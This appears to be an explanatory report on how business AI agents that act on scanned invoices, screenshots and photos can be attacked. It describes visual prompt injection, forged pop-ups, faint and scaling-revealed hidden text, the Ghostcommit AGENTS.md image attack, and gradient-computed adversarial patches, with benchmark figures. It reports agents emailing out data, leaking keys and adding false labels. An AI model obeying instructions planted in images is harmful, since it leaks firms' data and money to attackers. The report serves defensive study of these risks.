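# Safety Risks of Business AI Agents That Act on Images Without Human Review

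## How an AI agent turns an image into an action

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Businesses use agents to answer customers, enter data, pay bills and update records. Much of the information for these tasks comes as images, such as a scanned invoice, a customer's photo of a broken lamp, or the screen of an old accounting program that the agent can't access any other way. An agent that handles images uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands.

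Some firms have a person approve each payment or message that an agent prepares. Human review here means approving a particular action before it takes effect. Checking last week's payments on Monday doesn't count, because the money has already left. Without human review, the agent sends an email, issues a refund or changes a record based directly on the model's reading of an image, even if that reading is wrong.

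### The loop

Nearly all of these agents run on the same cycle. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Gemini models, sets it out for an agent that operates a web browser:

1. An image arrives. The program around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the user's request.
2. The model produces text. In Google's example the text names an action (click), a position (450 across, 120 down) and a reason (to reach the search box).
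3. A parser, the piece of code that reads the model's text, turns it into a command the computer can run. Gemini gives positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 whatever the size of the screen, so on a display of 1,440 by 900 pixels the parser converts this one to pixel 648 across and 108 down.
4. Software executes the command. The pointer moves and the click happens.
5. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model chooses the next action. The cycle stops when the model returns an answer with no action in it.

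The model requests actions, and a surrounding program carries them out on the computer. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for its GPT models, compares this program to hands on a keyboard and mouse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same loop for its Claude models, which have 17 available actions, including a zoom that fetches part of the screen at full resolution when the text is too small. Claude can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, and the program runs them in order. Because such a batch can finish a multistep job within one turn, Anthropic tells developers to put any human check before each individual action.

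Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the cycle as three functions. Without the attack they go on to study, it comes to this:

- text = M(image, task, history)
- action = P(text)
- new state = T(old state, action)

M is the model, P is the parser, and T is whatever the computer does in response. Because of the history term, an image from an early step can still influence an action several steps later. A bad output doesn't always change the computer, because the parser may reject it or the command may run and fail. When Liu and colleagues attacked small open models with doctored web images, their success rate was 84.5% counting only the text the model produced, but 20.3% counting real changes to the computer.

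Neither P nor T checks whether the action makes sense. The parser accepts a well-formed command to pay $12,000 just as it accepts one to pay $1,200. Unless the firm adds its own checks, that judgement depends entirely on M.

### Why a picture can give orders

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text converted into numbers. In a typical vision-language model, an encoder cuts the image into small squares and converts each into numbers of the same kind. These join the user's request in the sequence, and the model computes a continuation of the combined sequence. Developers using Anthropic's models likewise put the task and the screenshot into one list, and Anthropic recommends placing the text first because the clicks then land more accurately.

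Developers add markers to the input sequence to show where the user's turn begins and which material came from a tool, and AI companies train their models to give these parts different weight. But the markers are themselves just input, and the models follow this training only most of the time, so no mechanism in the model stops it from treating words in a picture as a command.

The agent cannot ignore all text in an image that sounds like instructions, because a legitimate invoice contains many instructions the firm wants it to follow, such as "pay within 30 days", "quote this reference" and "use the account below". A malicious instruction in the same typeface differs only in that the firm would not want the agent to follow it, and the agent cannot tell that from the pixels.

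In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, after the engineer Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line of hostile text could make OpenAI's GPT-3 drop its original instructions. Willison named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats a surname as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. When the instructions reach the model as part of an image, the attack is called visual prompt injection.

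Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the developer's own. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, PDFs and emails as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. It also supplies wording for this rule that developers can paste into the agent's instructions. The rule is sensible, but the model receives it as text in the same input stream as the image it is meant to guard against.

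### Screenshots, documents and photos

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and acts by clicking, typing or running commands. It appeals to businesses because it can operate software built for people, such as a supplier's web portal or a customer database that other programs cannot connect to. But a screenshot captures everything on the screen, so the model receives any advertisement, chat message or preview of an unread email along with the form the agent is filling in.

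These agents have become fairly capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists filling in online forms and updating customer records among the model's uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer tasks, the model scored 72.6% with partial credit, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Yet Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, noted that computer use, which Anthropic first offered as a trial in 2024, was still not a mainstream part of office work for most people.

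Documents are the more ordinary case. An agent reads an invoice and schedules the payment, checks a receipt against an expense claim, or reads CVs and writes to the applicants it has turned down. The agent usually acts by calling one of a few named functions set up by the developer, such as one that schedules a payment, rather than by clicking on a screen. The model writes the function's inputs as text. The loop is otherwise the same. Invoices and CVs come from outsiders who stand to gain from how the agent reads them, which is less often true of the firm's own accounting screen.

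Photos serve mostly as proof. A retailer's agent issues a refund when a shopper sends a picture of a cracked plate, and an insurer's agent values a claim from a driver's picture of a dented door. A firm can compare an invoice with an order or a delivery note, but a photo may be the only evidence that a $20 plate is cracked, because nobody will pay to ship it back.

### What current products ask before they act

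The three companies' defaults differ, and a buyer should not guess them from the brand.

Google's model comes with a separate safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked, or needing the user's confirmation. Its seven policies cover areas such as payments, outgoing messages and changes to sensitive records, and developers can switch some of them off. When an action needs confirmation, the model's reply includes a flag, but the developer's program has to stop and ask someone. In Google's sample code, the function for this is a placeholder that prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE". If a developer left it unchanged, the agent would approve every flagged action without asking anyone. Google can also scan screenshots for hidden instructions and block the action if it finds any, but only if the developer turns that feature on.

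In a guide for models older than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask for confirmation immediately before it sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or deletes data. It describes the confirmation policy as part of the developer's product design. OpenAI's finished products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, normally come with a confirmation policy and an automatic reviewer. A firm that builds an agent on the underlying model has to provide its own.

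By default, Anthropic scans screenshots for possible injections. When the scan flags one, it steers the model to check with the user whether the instruction came from them. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't suit some uses, including those without a person in the loop, and customers can ask Anthropic to turn it off. Unreviewed agents most need this protection, but it suits them least because there may be no one to answer the model's question. The developer's application is again responsible for confirming payments and messages.

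Whether a payment waits for human review therefore depends mainly on the firm that built the agent, and much less on which company's model it uses.

### How many firms let agents act unapproved

Surveys from 2026 give answers that run from nobody to well over half, mostly because they put different questions to different people.

At the high end, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For chat systems and virtual agents, 59% said theirs could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. This figure reflects what managers believe their own teams run, and it would include chatbots that only answer simple questions, such as when a store is open. A December survey by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics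 asked specifically about material business decisions. In that survey, 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve such decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

Steele (2026), in *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, describes a September survey of 513 managers at large US organizations, carried out for the automation company Zapier. Agents were in production at 71% of the organizations, up from 40% a year before, and their most common jobs were summarizing documents and extracting data from them. Use grew most in finance departments, from 24% to 41%. But only 30% of leaders at organizations with agents said the agents finished more than 60% of their tasks without a person stepping in.

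There are also signs that companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, found that 56% of organizations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered, and software releases differ from payments.

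In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesaler surveyed limited its agents to looking things up, as did 90% of retailers. Wholesale is the trade closest to the example below. No company in the survey fully allowed an agent to act by itself. The survey covered only 60 technology executives, all at US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, so it included few wholesalers.

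Usage records don't depend on what managers believe. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to the software vendor Cosmic, the study found that 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These records are limited, however, because about half the activity was software engineering and 4% was finance and accounting.

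None of these sources treats agents that act on images separately. Together they suggest that agents already commonly act without review where the stakes are low, and that in mid-2026 large firms in the goods trade were still restricting agents from handling money. The trend is towards more unreviewed action, given how quickly finance departments are adopting agents.

### An invented wholesaler

This example uses a made-up firm and made-up numbers. A wholesaler of household goods runs an agent that reads 2,000 scanned invoices a month, averaging $1,200 each (about $2.4 million in total), and 600 customer photos of damaged goods, with an average refund of $60 (about $36,000 in total). The agent can send email, issue refunds and schedule payments, and no person approves these actions beforehand. The firm gives its agent more autonomy than any wholesaler in the PYMNTS survey does.

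A packaging supplier emails a firm the scan of a genuine invoice for 400 cartons at $3 each. The total of $1,200 is due in 30 days, and the footer gives a bank account number. The program around the model takes the scan from the email and sends it to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions (read each invoice, schedule the payment for the due date, confirm to the supplier) and a list of the three actions the agent can take.

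The model outputs a line of text that requests a scheduled payment and gives the payee, account number, amount and date. The parser checks the form of this line and finds that scheduling a payment is on the list of actions, the amount is a number, and the date field contains a date. The payment software queues the $1,200 payment for the bank and returns a confirmation. After the confirmation is added to its input, the model writes a two-sentence email to the supplier, and the mail software sends it. The model's next output contains no action, so the loop ends and the program fetches the next scan.

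Everything went right in this case, and the supplier will be paid. But the model took the payee, account number, amount and date all from the picture. The software did not check with the warehouse that received the cartons or the employee who ordered them, and it would have put a different picture through the same steps.

A scanned invoice could do harm by carrying an instruction, such as a line of small print telling the agent to use another account or email out the customer list. This is a visual prompt injection. The scan could also be an adversarial image, whose pixels someone has adjusted by computation to push the model towards a chosen output. An adversarial image need not contain any hidden text, and a person might see only an ordinary invoice with a slightly grainy logo.

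In the remaining case, the picture is false or the model misreads it, without anyone manipulating the model. A forged invoice for cartons that never existed is false evidence. It shows something untrue but gives the agent no instruction, and the model may read every character correctly. A misreading can happen without an attacker, for example when a fold in the paper hides the decimal point in "1200.00" on an honest supplier's invoice. The wholesaler may then schedule a payment of $120,000.

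## Images that contain instructions for the agent

A common protection against prompt injection is a text filter, software that checks incoming text for hostile instructions before the model receives it. The filter can check the body of an email, the code of a web page or the text stored inside a PDF. It cannot check the words in a scanned invoice, because the file stores them as coloured dots that become words only when the model reads the image, after the filter has run.

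In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, publicised this gap under the name InkJect. IT-Online reported DeepKeep's finding that the major AI companies' guardrails against text injection did not extend to images, and that models acted on instructions hidden in pictures without any indication to the user. DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, but academic researchers have found and measured the same weakness.

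A firm can reduce the risk from instructions in images by extracting the words from each image with optical character recognition (OCR) and then filtering them. How much this helps depends on how the attacker has presented the words.

### Text in plain view

In the simplest attack, the instruction is in plain view, at the foot of a page or in the middle of a chat screenshot. The model receives the same words a person would see, so the attack relies on nobody opening the file. OCR would extract the instruction correctly, but a filter would still have to distinguish it from the ordinary requests in honest invoices. For example, a request to email a list of other suppliers has almost the same wording as a normal request to email proof of payment.

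*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents obey visible instructions of this kind. Its 306 test cases run on working copies of five platforms: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, a user gives the agent a harmless task, such as buying the cheapest glasses. While doing it, the agent encounters text in which an attacker sets a second task, such as finding a file of bank details on the computer and copying them into a form. The text appears as a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and as an ordinary message in Messenger and email. The researchers accept that a person would usually notice the text, but they assume that no one is watching.

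The agents ran in an isolated test environment, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the attacker's task. Three language models judged this from the logs, and their majority vote matched human judgement 95% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of each case.

| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.5, full computer access | Claude Sonnet 3.7, full computer access | Six models in a browser agent, lowest to highest |
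|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4 | 31.7 | 73.7–100 |
| Booking.com | 12.2 | 36.7 | 75.4–98.3 |
| BBC News | 0.0 | 16.7 | 49.1–96.5 |
| Messenger | 51.3 | 46.2 | 16.7–76.7 |
| Email | 44.9 | 37.2 | 30.0–50.0 |

The right-hand column is the weaker evidence about images because the browser agents also read each page's underlying code, which contained the same text. One of the six models, DeepSeek-V3, doesn't accept images, yet the pop-ups succeeded against it in 75% to 83% of cases. The two Claude agents worked from screenshots, so their columns are better evidence of what an image can do. They also had protections from Anthropic that the browser agents lacked, and they faced a different set of cases, so the difference between their results and the browser agents' results has several possible causes. Messenger supplied only 23 of the 306 cases, so its figures are rough.

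The email results matter most for a business. Sonnet 3.5 resisted nearly all the pop-ups on Amazon and the BBC site, and on the BBC site it explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases. In email, neither model recognised the attack in more than 16% of cases. Cao and colleagues think this is because a pop-up asking for files looks odd on a news site, whereas a request in an email looks like most other emails.

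In a further test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two different jobs on the same email platform. It attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when its job was to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when its job was only to summarize them. Some of these attempts would have failed, but an agent whose normal work includes sending messages seems much more likely to follow an attacker's instruction to send another.

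Moving the malicious message from the top of the inbox to the bottom had no consistent effect. Sonnet 3.5 did worse with late messages and Sonnet 3.7 with early ones. The researchers also added a warning about attacks to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The warning lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others, with no significant difference overall.

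### Forged dialogs and pop-ups

A computer-use agent can't ignore every dialog box that appears on the screen. Software often displays them when a session has expired or a file already exists, and an agent that never responded would get stuck. An attacker can exploit this by drawing a box that looks like one of these.

An advertisement can imitate a warning from the operating system or the website. A person might well believe it, though many would be suspicious of an Android alert in the middle of a shopping page. The model receives the same picture. The computer tracks which program drew each box, but a screenshot doesn't record this, so a real system dialog and an imitation can reach the model as identical pixels. OCR helps little because the wording can also be identical, and a filter strict enough to block the fake warning would also block the real one.

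Zhang and colleagues tested pop-up attacks on computer-use agents in 2024. According to Cao and colleagues, the attacks' high success rates depended on the attacker knowing things an outsider normally would not, and the study counted clicks on the pop-up without tracking what happened next.

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,083 cases and nine models. The researchers took harmless tasks from existing test collections, picked a step where a conflicting instruction could change what the agent did, and replaced the image at that step with one containing a forged notice. Some notices asked for something destructive, such as resetting a device. Others asked for an action outside the task, or for private data. In each case, every model received the same notice only once.

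The document cases resemble everyday office work. The researchers put forged audit stamps on receipts and fake management notices on CVs. In one example, the user asked for a candidate's latest role and main strengths. The model supplied both and added that it had changed the candidate's compliance status to "Risk". A recruiter skimming that summary would see a false compliance status alongside an accurate account of the candidate's skills.

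The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's output matched what the attacker wanted. Every figure except the range is an average over the nine models. The last two columns come from reruns with different standing instructions.

| Type of task | Cases | Original instructions | Lowest to highest model | Neutral instructions | Original plus a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 200 | 43.0 | 22.0–62.5 | 37.7 | 12.5 |
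| Documents | 200 | 48.9 | 21.0–79.0 | 45.3 | 14.1 |
| Phone screens | 283 | 51.2 | 30.4–78.1 | 46.5 | 15.1 |
| Desktop screens | 209 | 63.7 | 14.4–84.7 | 59.2 | 30.1 |
| Video | 191 | 69.2 | 40.8–88.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 |
| Average | | 55.2 | | 50.6 | 19.5 |

On documents, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate (21.0%), followed by GPT-5 (51.5%) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (58.0%). ByteDance's SEED-1.8 had the highest.

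These figures measure only the models' outputs, which no software carried out. On websites, phones and desktops, an attack succeeded if the model named a click position inside the malicious button. On documents and video, it succeeded if the model's text followed the notice's instructions, for instance by including a false label or a malicious link. So the 48.9% on documents means that the models' answers complied about half the time. The share of attacks that would move data or money at a real firm could differ, because there an answer has to pass through the parser, the agent's permissions and the mail software before it has any effect.

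On screens, an attack could also count as a failure because the model's click missed. In one desktop case, the model wrote that it would click the "AUTHORIZE" button on a forged box but gave a position outside the button. Cui and colleagues therefore kept a second count that includes such misses, along with cases where the model abandoned its task or produced unusable output. On desktop screens, this raises Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate from 42.6% to 79.0%. Some of that gap is due to bad aim, which is not a reliable protection because developers are trying to make models click more accurately. On documents, which require no aiming, the average rises only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

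The researchers originally told the desktop agent to trust on-screen prompts, and told the document agent that it had to comply with administrative notices inside documents. These instructions favoured the attacker more than a sensible firm's would. But when the researchers removed them and told the models not to give stamps, pop-ups or notices priority over the user's task, the average fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%. Most of the obedience must therefore have a cause other than the badly written instructions.

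A different addition lowered the average much more, to 19.5%. The researchers put two sentences at the top of the original instructions, telling the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to give that rule priority. In VPI-Bench, by contrast, a warning had no significant effect. The models, attacks and scoring all differ, so it is hard to say why. One possible explanation is that a model told to refuse malicious activity may recognise a blatant attack, such as a notice about a fatal system error, but miss a polite request in an email. Cui and colleagues didn't report whether the added rule also made the models refuse legitimate work.

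A low attack rate can also make a weak model look safe. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had the lowest attack rates in four of the five types of task, but it also completed the fewest tasks in four of the five when it wasn't under attack.

The test conditions were artificial in ways that both overstate and understate the real risk. The attacker could insert a forged notice directly into a screenshot at a well-chosen moment, which is difficult to do to a firm's own accounting screen but easy with an invoice, since the attacker makes the whole document. However, a real attacker could try several versions and adapt them to the target. The models tested are also no longer the newest; GPT-5, for example, is older than GPT-6 Astra.

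### Text too faint for people to notice

An attacker who expects someone to glance at the image can write the instructions in almost the same colour as the background. A person sees a plain or slightly uneven patch. The computer stores colours as numbers, however, and the small difference between the numbers for the letters and the background can be enough for the model to read the words.

The effect on OCR is less predictable. Many OCR programs first convert the page to pure black and white, which can erase faint letters. If that happens, the filter finds no instructions in the OCR text and approves the page, but the model reads the original in colour.

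The best-known product demonstration involved Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. A user can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, showed that faint text in such a screenshot could make the assistant use its browser tools on the attacker's behalf. The assistant has the user's logins, so on a work computer it might be able to reach company email or a bank account. The researchers suspected that Comet extracted the faint text with OCR and passed it to the model mixed in with the user's question, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public.

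Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Their timeline lists no reply and no fix. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and, they explain in *Agentic Browser Security*, is developing a browsing agent. That is a reason to read their general remarks about rivals with some care, but their demonstration still shows that the attack worked on a product people were using, though not how often it would work.

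Hiding instructions doesn't always help the attacker. The Brave researchers found that Fellou, another AI browser, was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a web page as soon as the user asked it to go there. That attack used the page's text, not an image.

Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that automatically hides instructions in ordinary photographs. It chooses where to put the words and matches their size and colour to the surroundings. The researchers tested it with 12 types of prompt on GPT-4-turbo, which was already an old model by then.

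Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTypo*, treated concealment as a trade-off. Larger, darker words are easier for the model to read and easier for a person to notice. Their program searches for a compromise by giving each candidate image a score with two parts:

score = reading error + λ × visible change

The reading error is low when other vision-language models, asked to describe the picture, output the attacker's words. The visible change measures how different the picture looks from the original, and the weight λ reflects how much the attacker cares about being noticed. A lower score is better for the attacker. This is a black-box attack because the program needs no access to the target model's internal workings.

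In one study, the attacker is a dishonest seller who can change only their own listings. Across 77 tasks on a classifieds site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum, the seller tries to make a shopper's agent do something specific, such as choose a certain item or report the wrong email address. Against a GPT-4o agent, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when the seller changed only the image, and 68% of the time when they also added text to the listing. An earlier method, which uses computed pixel patterns without any words, succeeded 23% and 26% of the time, respectively, and never made the agent report a wrong email address. A pixel pattern can push a model towards a different colour, but an email address has to be exact, and written words can spell it out.

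The 45% comes from the strongest version of the program, which tries a wording on a simulated agent, revises it and keeps what worked for later attacks, so the figure doesn't describe a seller's first attempt. The agent also had two chances to read the hidden words, because the test setup gave it a written description of every picture along with the screenshot. The models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the study appeared.

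### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Phones take larger photos than most models need, so many programs shrink an image before sending it to the model. The person who uploads the photo sees the original, and the model receives the smaller copy, which usually looks the same.

A shrunken copy of an image can look different from the original because shrinking discards information. The software calculates each pixel of the copy from a group of pixels in the original. A common method uses 16 neighbouring pixels and gives some much more weight than others. If the original contains very fine detail, the copy can show a pattern that wasn't visible before. A harmless example is a finely striped jacket on television that seems to shimmer with broad bands that aren't in the cloth.

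*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that uses images in which readable text appears after software shrinks them. Products shrink images in different ways, so the researchers first had to work out which method each target used.

In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a Google agent that takes typed commands and was connected to Zapier, a service that links different apps. The shrunken copy of the picture contained an instruction that led the agent to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The agent did not ask for permission because the Zapier connection's default settings approved every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, a product from another company.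 In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the user still saw the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and mentions no fix by Google.

A text filter that runs OCR on every file still misses this attack if it reads the original image, where the words aren't legible. A human reviewer who opens the original misses it too. The check has to use the exact copy that the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all, or at least showing users a preview of the shrunken copy, but a preview doesn't help when nobody is watching the agent.

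In the wholesaler's case, such instructions would most likely arrive in the 600 photos that customers send each month. The photos come from phones and are probably large enough for the software to shrink, and the senders are often strangers to the firm.

### A picture that another file tells the agent to trust

In the attacks described so far, the agent encounters the image while doing its task. In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group published Ghostcommit, an attack in which a text file directs the agent to the image.

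Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that write software. Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which tells these agents what conventions to follow. An outsider proposes a change that adds an innocent-looking PNG image to the project and a line in AGENTS.md pointing to it. The malicious instructions are only in the image. Later, when a developer gives the agent an unrelated task, the agent opens the image as part of the project's conventions, reads the project's passwords and keys, and writes them into the code in disguised form, where the attacker can collect them.

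This attack got past human review as well as text filters. Software teams normally have a person approve each proposed change, but the reviewer reads the code and skips the picture, so the approval step doesn't protect the firm from instructions in the image. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers' summary: "Nobody looks at images. That's the core of the entire attack."

The researchers also ran the same model in different products. Claude Sonnet followed the instructions in the picture in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, it read the same picture but refused, stating that it would be inappropriate to pass on secrets. Claude Code refused with every model they tried. The program around the model controls which files it loads, which of them it presents as trusted and what rules it adds, and in this test it affected the outcome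 more than the choice of model did. A firm that has tested a model in one product therefore can't assume that the result holds in another. Malwarebytes reports no response from the companies behind Cursor and Antigravity.

### An invoice with an extra line of small print

Suppose the wholesaler's packaging supplier sends its usual $1,200 invoice for cartons. This one has a new line in small print beneath the bank details, with an instruction for whoever processes the invoice to email the wholesaler's supplier list to a certain address. The supplier may have added the line, or a criminal may have broken into the supplier's mailbox and altered the scan. The criminal could use the list to send the wholesaler fake invoices in the names of firms it pays.

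For the list to get out, several things have to happen in turn, and the chain can break at any of them.

A written instruction in an image can affect the agent only if the model can read it. On a page scanned at 300 dots per inch, six-point type is about 25 dots high. If the program shrinks the page to 1,000 dots across, the type is about 10 dots high, and the model may not be able to read it. This protection would be accidental, and the firm would lose it by moving to a model that accepts larger images.

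For the attack to work, the model must then follow the instruction. It may ignore the line because it is looking for an amount and a date, or it may recognise the request as suspicious. The benchmarks suggest that relying on either is unsafe. The wholesaler has increased the risk by telling its agent to email the supplier to confirm each payment, so the agent, like the Gemini agent that replied to messages, already has a reason to write to this company.

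Next, the wholesaler's agent needs the list, but it has no permitted action for looking anything up. If the program starts afresh for each invoice, the model has the details of only one supplier, who already knows them. If the program instead processes a day's roughly 100 invoices in one session and keeps the earlier ones in the model's input, the agent could pass on the names, account numbers and amounts for every supplier in that day's invoices.

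Someone in the finance department might reasonably suggest letting the agent search the supplier database, so that it can check each invoice's bank account against the one on file. This would help against forged invoices, but it would also give the agent access to the complete supplier list, which an attacker could try to make it send by putting instructions in an image.

The last step is sending the email, which the parser would allow because the command is well formed and permitted. If the mail software accepted only addresses already on file, it would block a message to a stranger but not a reply to the packaging supplier's usual address. A criminal who controls that mailbox would want the list sent there.

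If nothing interrupts this sequence, there may be little to notice afterwards. The cartons were real, the $1,200 goes to the right account on the right day, and the supplier gets its confirmation. Even a manager who approved every payment by hand would have approved this one, because the harm was in an email the manager never saw.

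## Images computed to steer the model

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture, such as a product photo or a logo, with many tiny colour changes that steer the model. A good enough OCR program can recover hidden written instructions, however faint, but it may find nothing in an adversarial image because the colour changes need not form words.

### What the attacker computes

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The model uses these numbers, along with the text it receives, to calculate how probable each possible next word is. Changing one number shifts those probabilities very slightly, so the attacker looks for many small changes that add up. In symbols, the attacker wants the δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

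average of L(M(image + δ, request), target) over many screens and requests

- M is the model, and the target is the text the attacker wants from it, such as a command.
- δ is the set of colour changes. It is zero outside the part of the screen the attacker controls.
- L, the loss, measures how improbable the model finds the target. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain to produce that text.
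- No number in δ may be larger than a limit, ε, which keeps the changes hard to see.

An attacker who uploads a product photo as a seller can't know what else will be on the page or what the shopper will ask for, so the attacker computes the image by averaging over many possible screens and requests.

To find δ, a program calculates the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to reduce the loss. It adjusts all the values slightly, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this thousands of times. The calculation traces the loss back through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so this is usually a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internal workings. Anyone has that access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private. An attacker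 without the weights could try random changes and study the model's replies, but a picture of 700 by 500 pixels has about a million colour values to search through.

The other option is to compute the image on an open model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one. Attacks can transfer because different models may respond to similar patterns in a picture, but this is much less dependable than attacking a model directly.

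Most of the studies below limit each colour change to 8 or 16 steps out of 255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked participants to pick out the altered pictures from a mixture of altered and untouched ones. Participants found 42% of the altered pictures at the 16-step limit and 27% at the 8-step limit. An employee who isn't looking for tampering would presumably find fewer.

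### From one picture to a whole screen

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (Wu, Koh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of agents, the attacker could alter a single picture on a web page. In some of the study's 200 tasks, the attacker tried to give the agent false information, such as that a planter held five plants instead of one. In others, the attacker tried to make it do an unrelated job, such as posting a comment.

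The main target was an agent built on GPT-4V, a closed OpenAI model. Many agents at the time also used a captioner, a small open model that described each picture for the main model. The researchers had the captioner's weights, so they computed a picture that made it write a caption of their choosing, which GPT-4V then received as input. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 75% of the tasks involving a false belief and in over 57% of those involving an unrelated job. When the researchers removed the captioner, they had to rely on transfer, and the success rate was 21%. It was 43% when GPT-4V wrote its own captions.

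These models are long out of date, but the weakness doesn't depend on their age. A firm that pays for a closed model may still use an open one to describe photos or read scans for it, and an attacker can then use the open model to compute an image that steers the agent. But in this study, removing the open captioning model reduced the share of steps the agent got right on tasks with no attack, from 89% to 65%.

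In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that read a whole Windows screen. Their "malicious image patch" covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post. They computed the patch to make the model output a complete short program, so the agent didn't have to plan anything itself. One program used up the computer's memory, and another opened a pornographic website. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the program exactly.

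The researchers first computed patches for one screen and one request. These always worked with that screen and request, and often with other requests, but never on a different screen. The researchers then computed new patches over 12 screens and 12 requests together. On screens and requests not used in the computation, these patches worked every time when the model always chose its most probable next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose with normal randomness.

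Further tests made smaller changes to the agent, again with the model choosing its most probable words:

- The researchers replaced the software that labels buttons and text on the screen before the model receives it. The patches still succeeded 40% to 98% of the time.
- The agent met the patch partway through a job, after opening a browser and finding the website. On new screens, success was 67% for one program and 42% for the other.
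- A single patch, computed on three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 together, worked every time on all three.

But that last patch failed on a fourth version of Llama 3.2, even though one of the three was the same model with extra training to follow instructions. Making a model reproduce a whole program word for word seems to require computing the patch on that exact model.

### A product picture that attracts the agent

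An attacker who only wants to influence a choice doesn't need exact text. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) studied a dishonest seller who wants shopping agents to pick their product. The seller controls one photo in a grid of five but doesn't know where the shop will place it. Where the agent must click depends on that position, so the seller can't use a fixed click as the target.

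The researchers instead aimed at the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input as it produces each word. Their program adjusted the photo to increase this ratio:

attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole screenshot

It averaged over all five positions and over changing sets of rival products. In tests on a mock shop with four open models, agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time when its photo was altered and 20.7% of the time when it was not. Printing "Choose this product" on the photo raised the figure only to 35.5%, and a shopper would notice the words. On a mock booking site with eight listings, agents chose the target listing 50.5% of the time with the altered photo and 11.2% with the original.

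A filter for harmful actions has little to detect here, because the user asked the agent to buy a product. The seller can also test the photo on a private copy of the model and upload it only after it works.

Many firms use a fine-tune, an open model that they or a supplier have trained further for a particular job. The attacker can't download a private fine-tune but can often download the original. Seip and Hein used the original models to compute photos, then tested them on four fine-tunes. On three, the success rates stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original's. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, the rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% when the agent wrote out its reasoning, and from 80.8% to 35.0% when it gave only an action. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken the attack, but firms can't rely on it.

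The seller also doesn't need to know exactly which model a shopper's agent uses. The researchers computed photos that each targeted three open models at once, and their success rate was 5 to 24 percentage points lower than that of photos made for one model.

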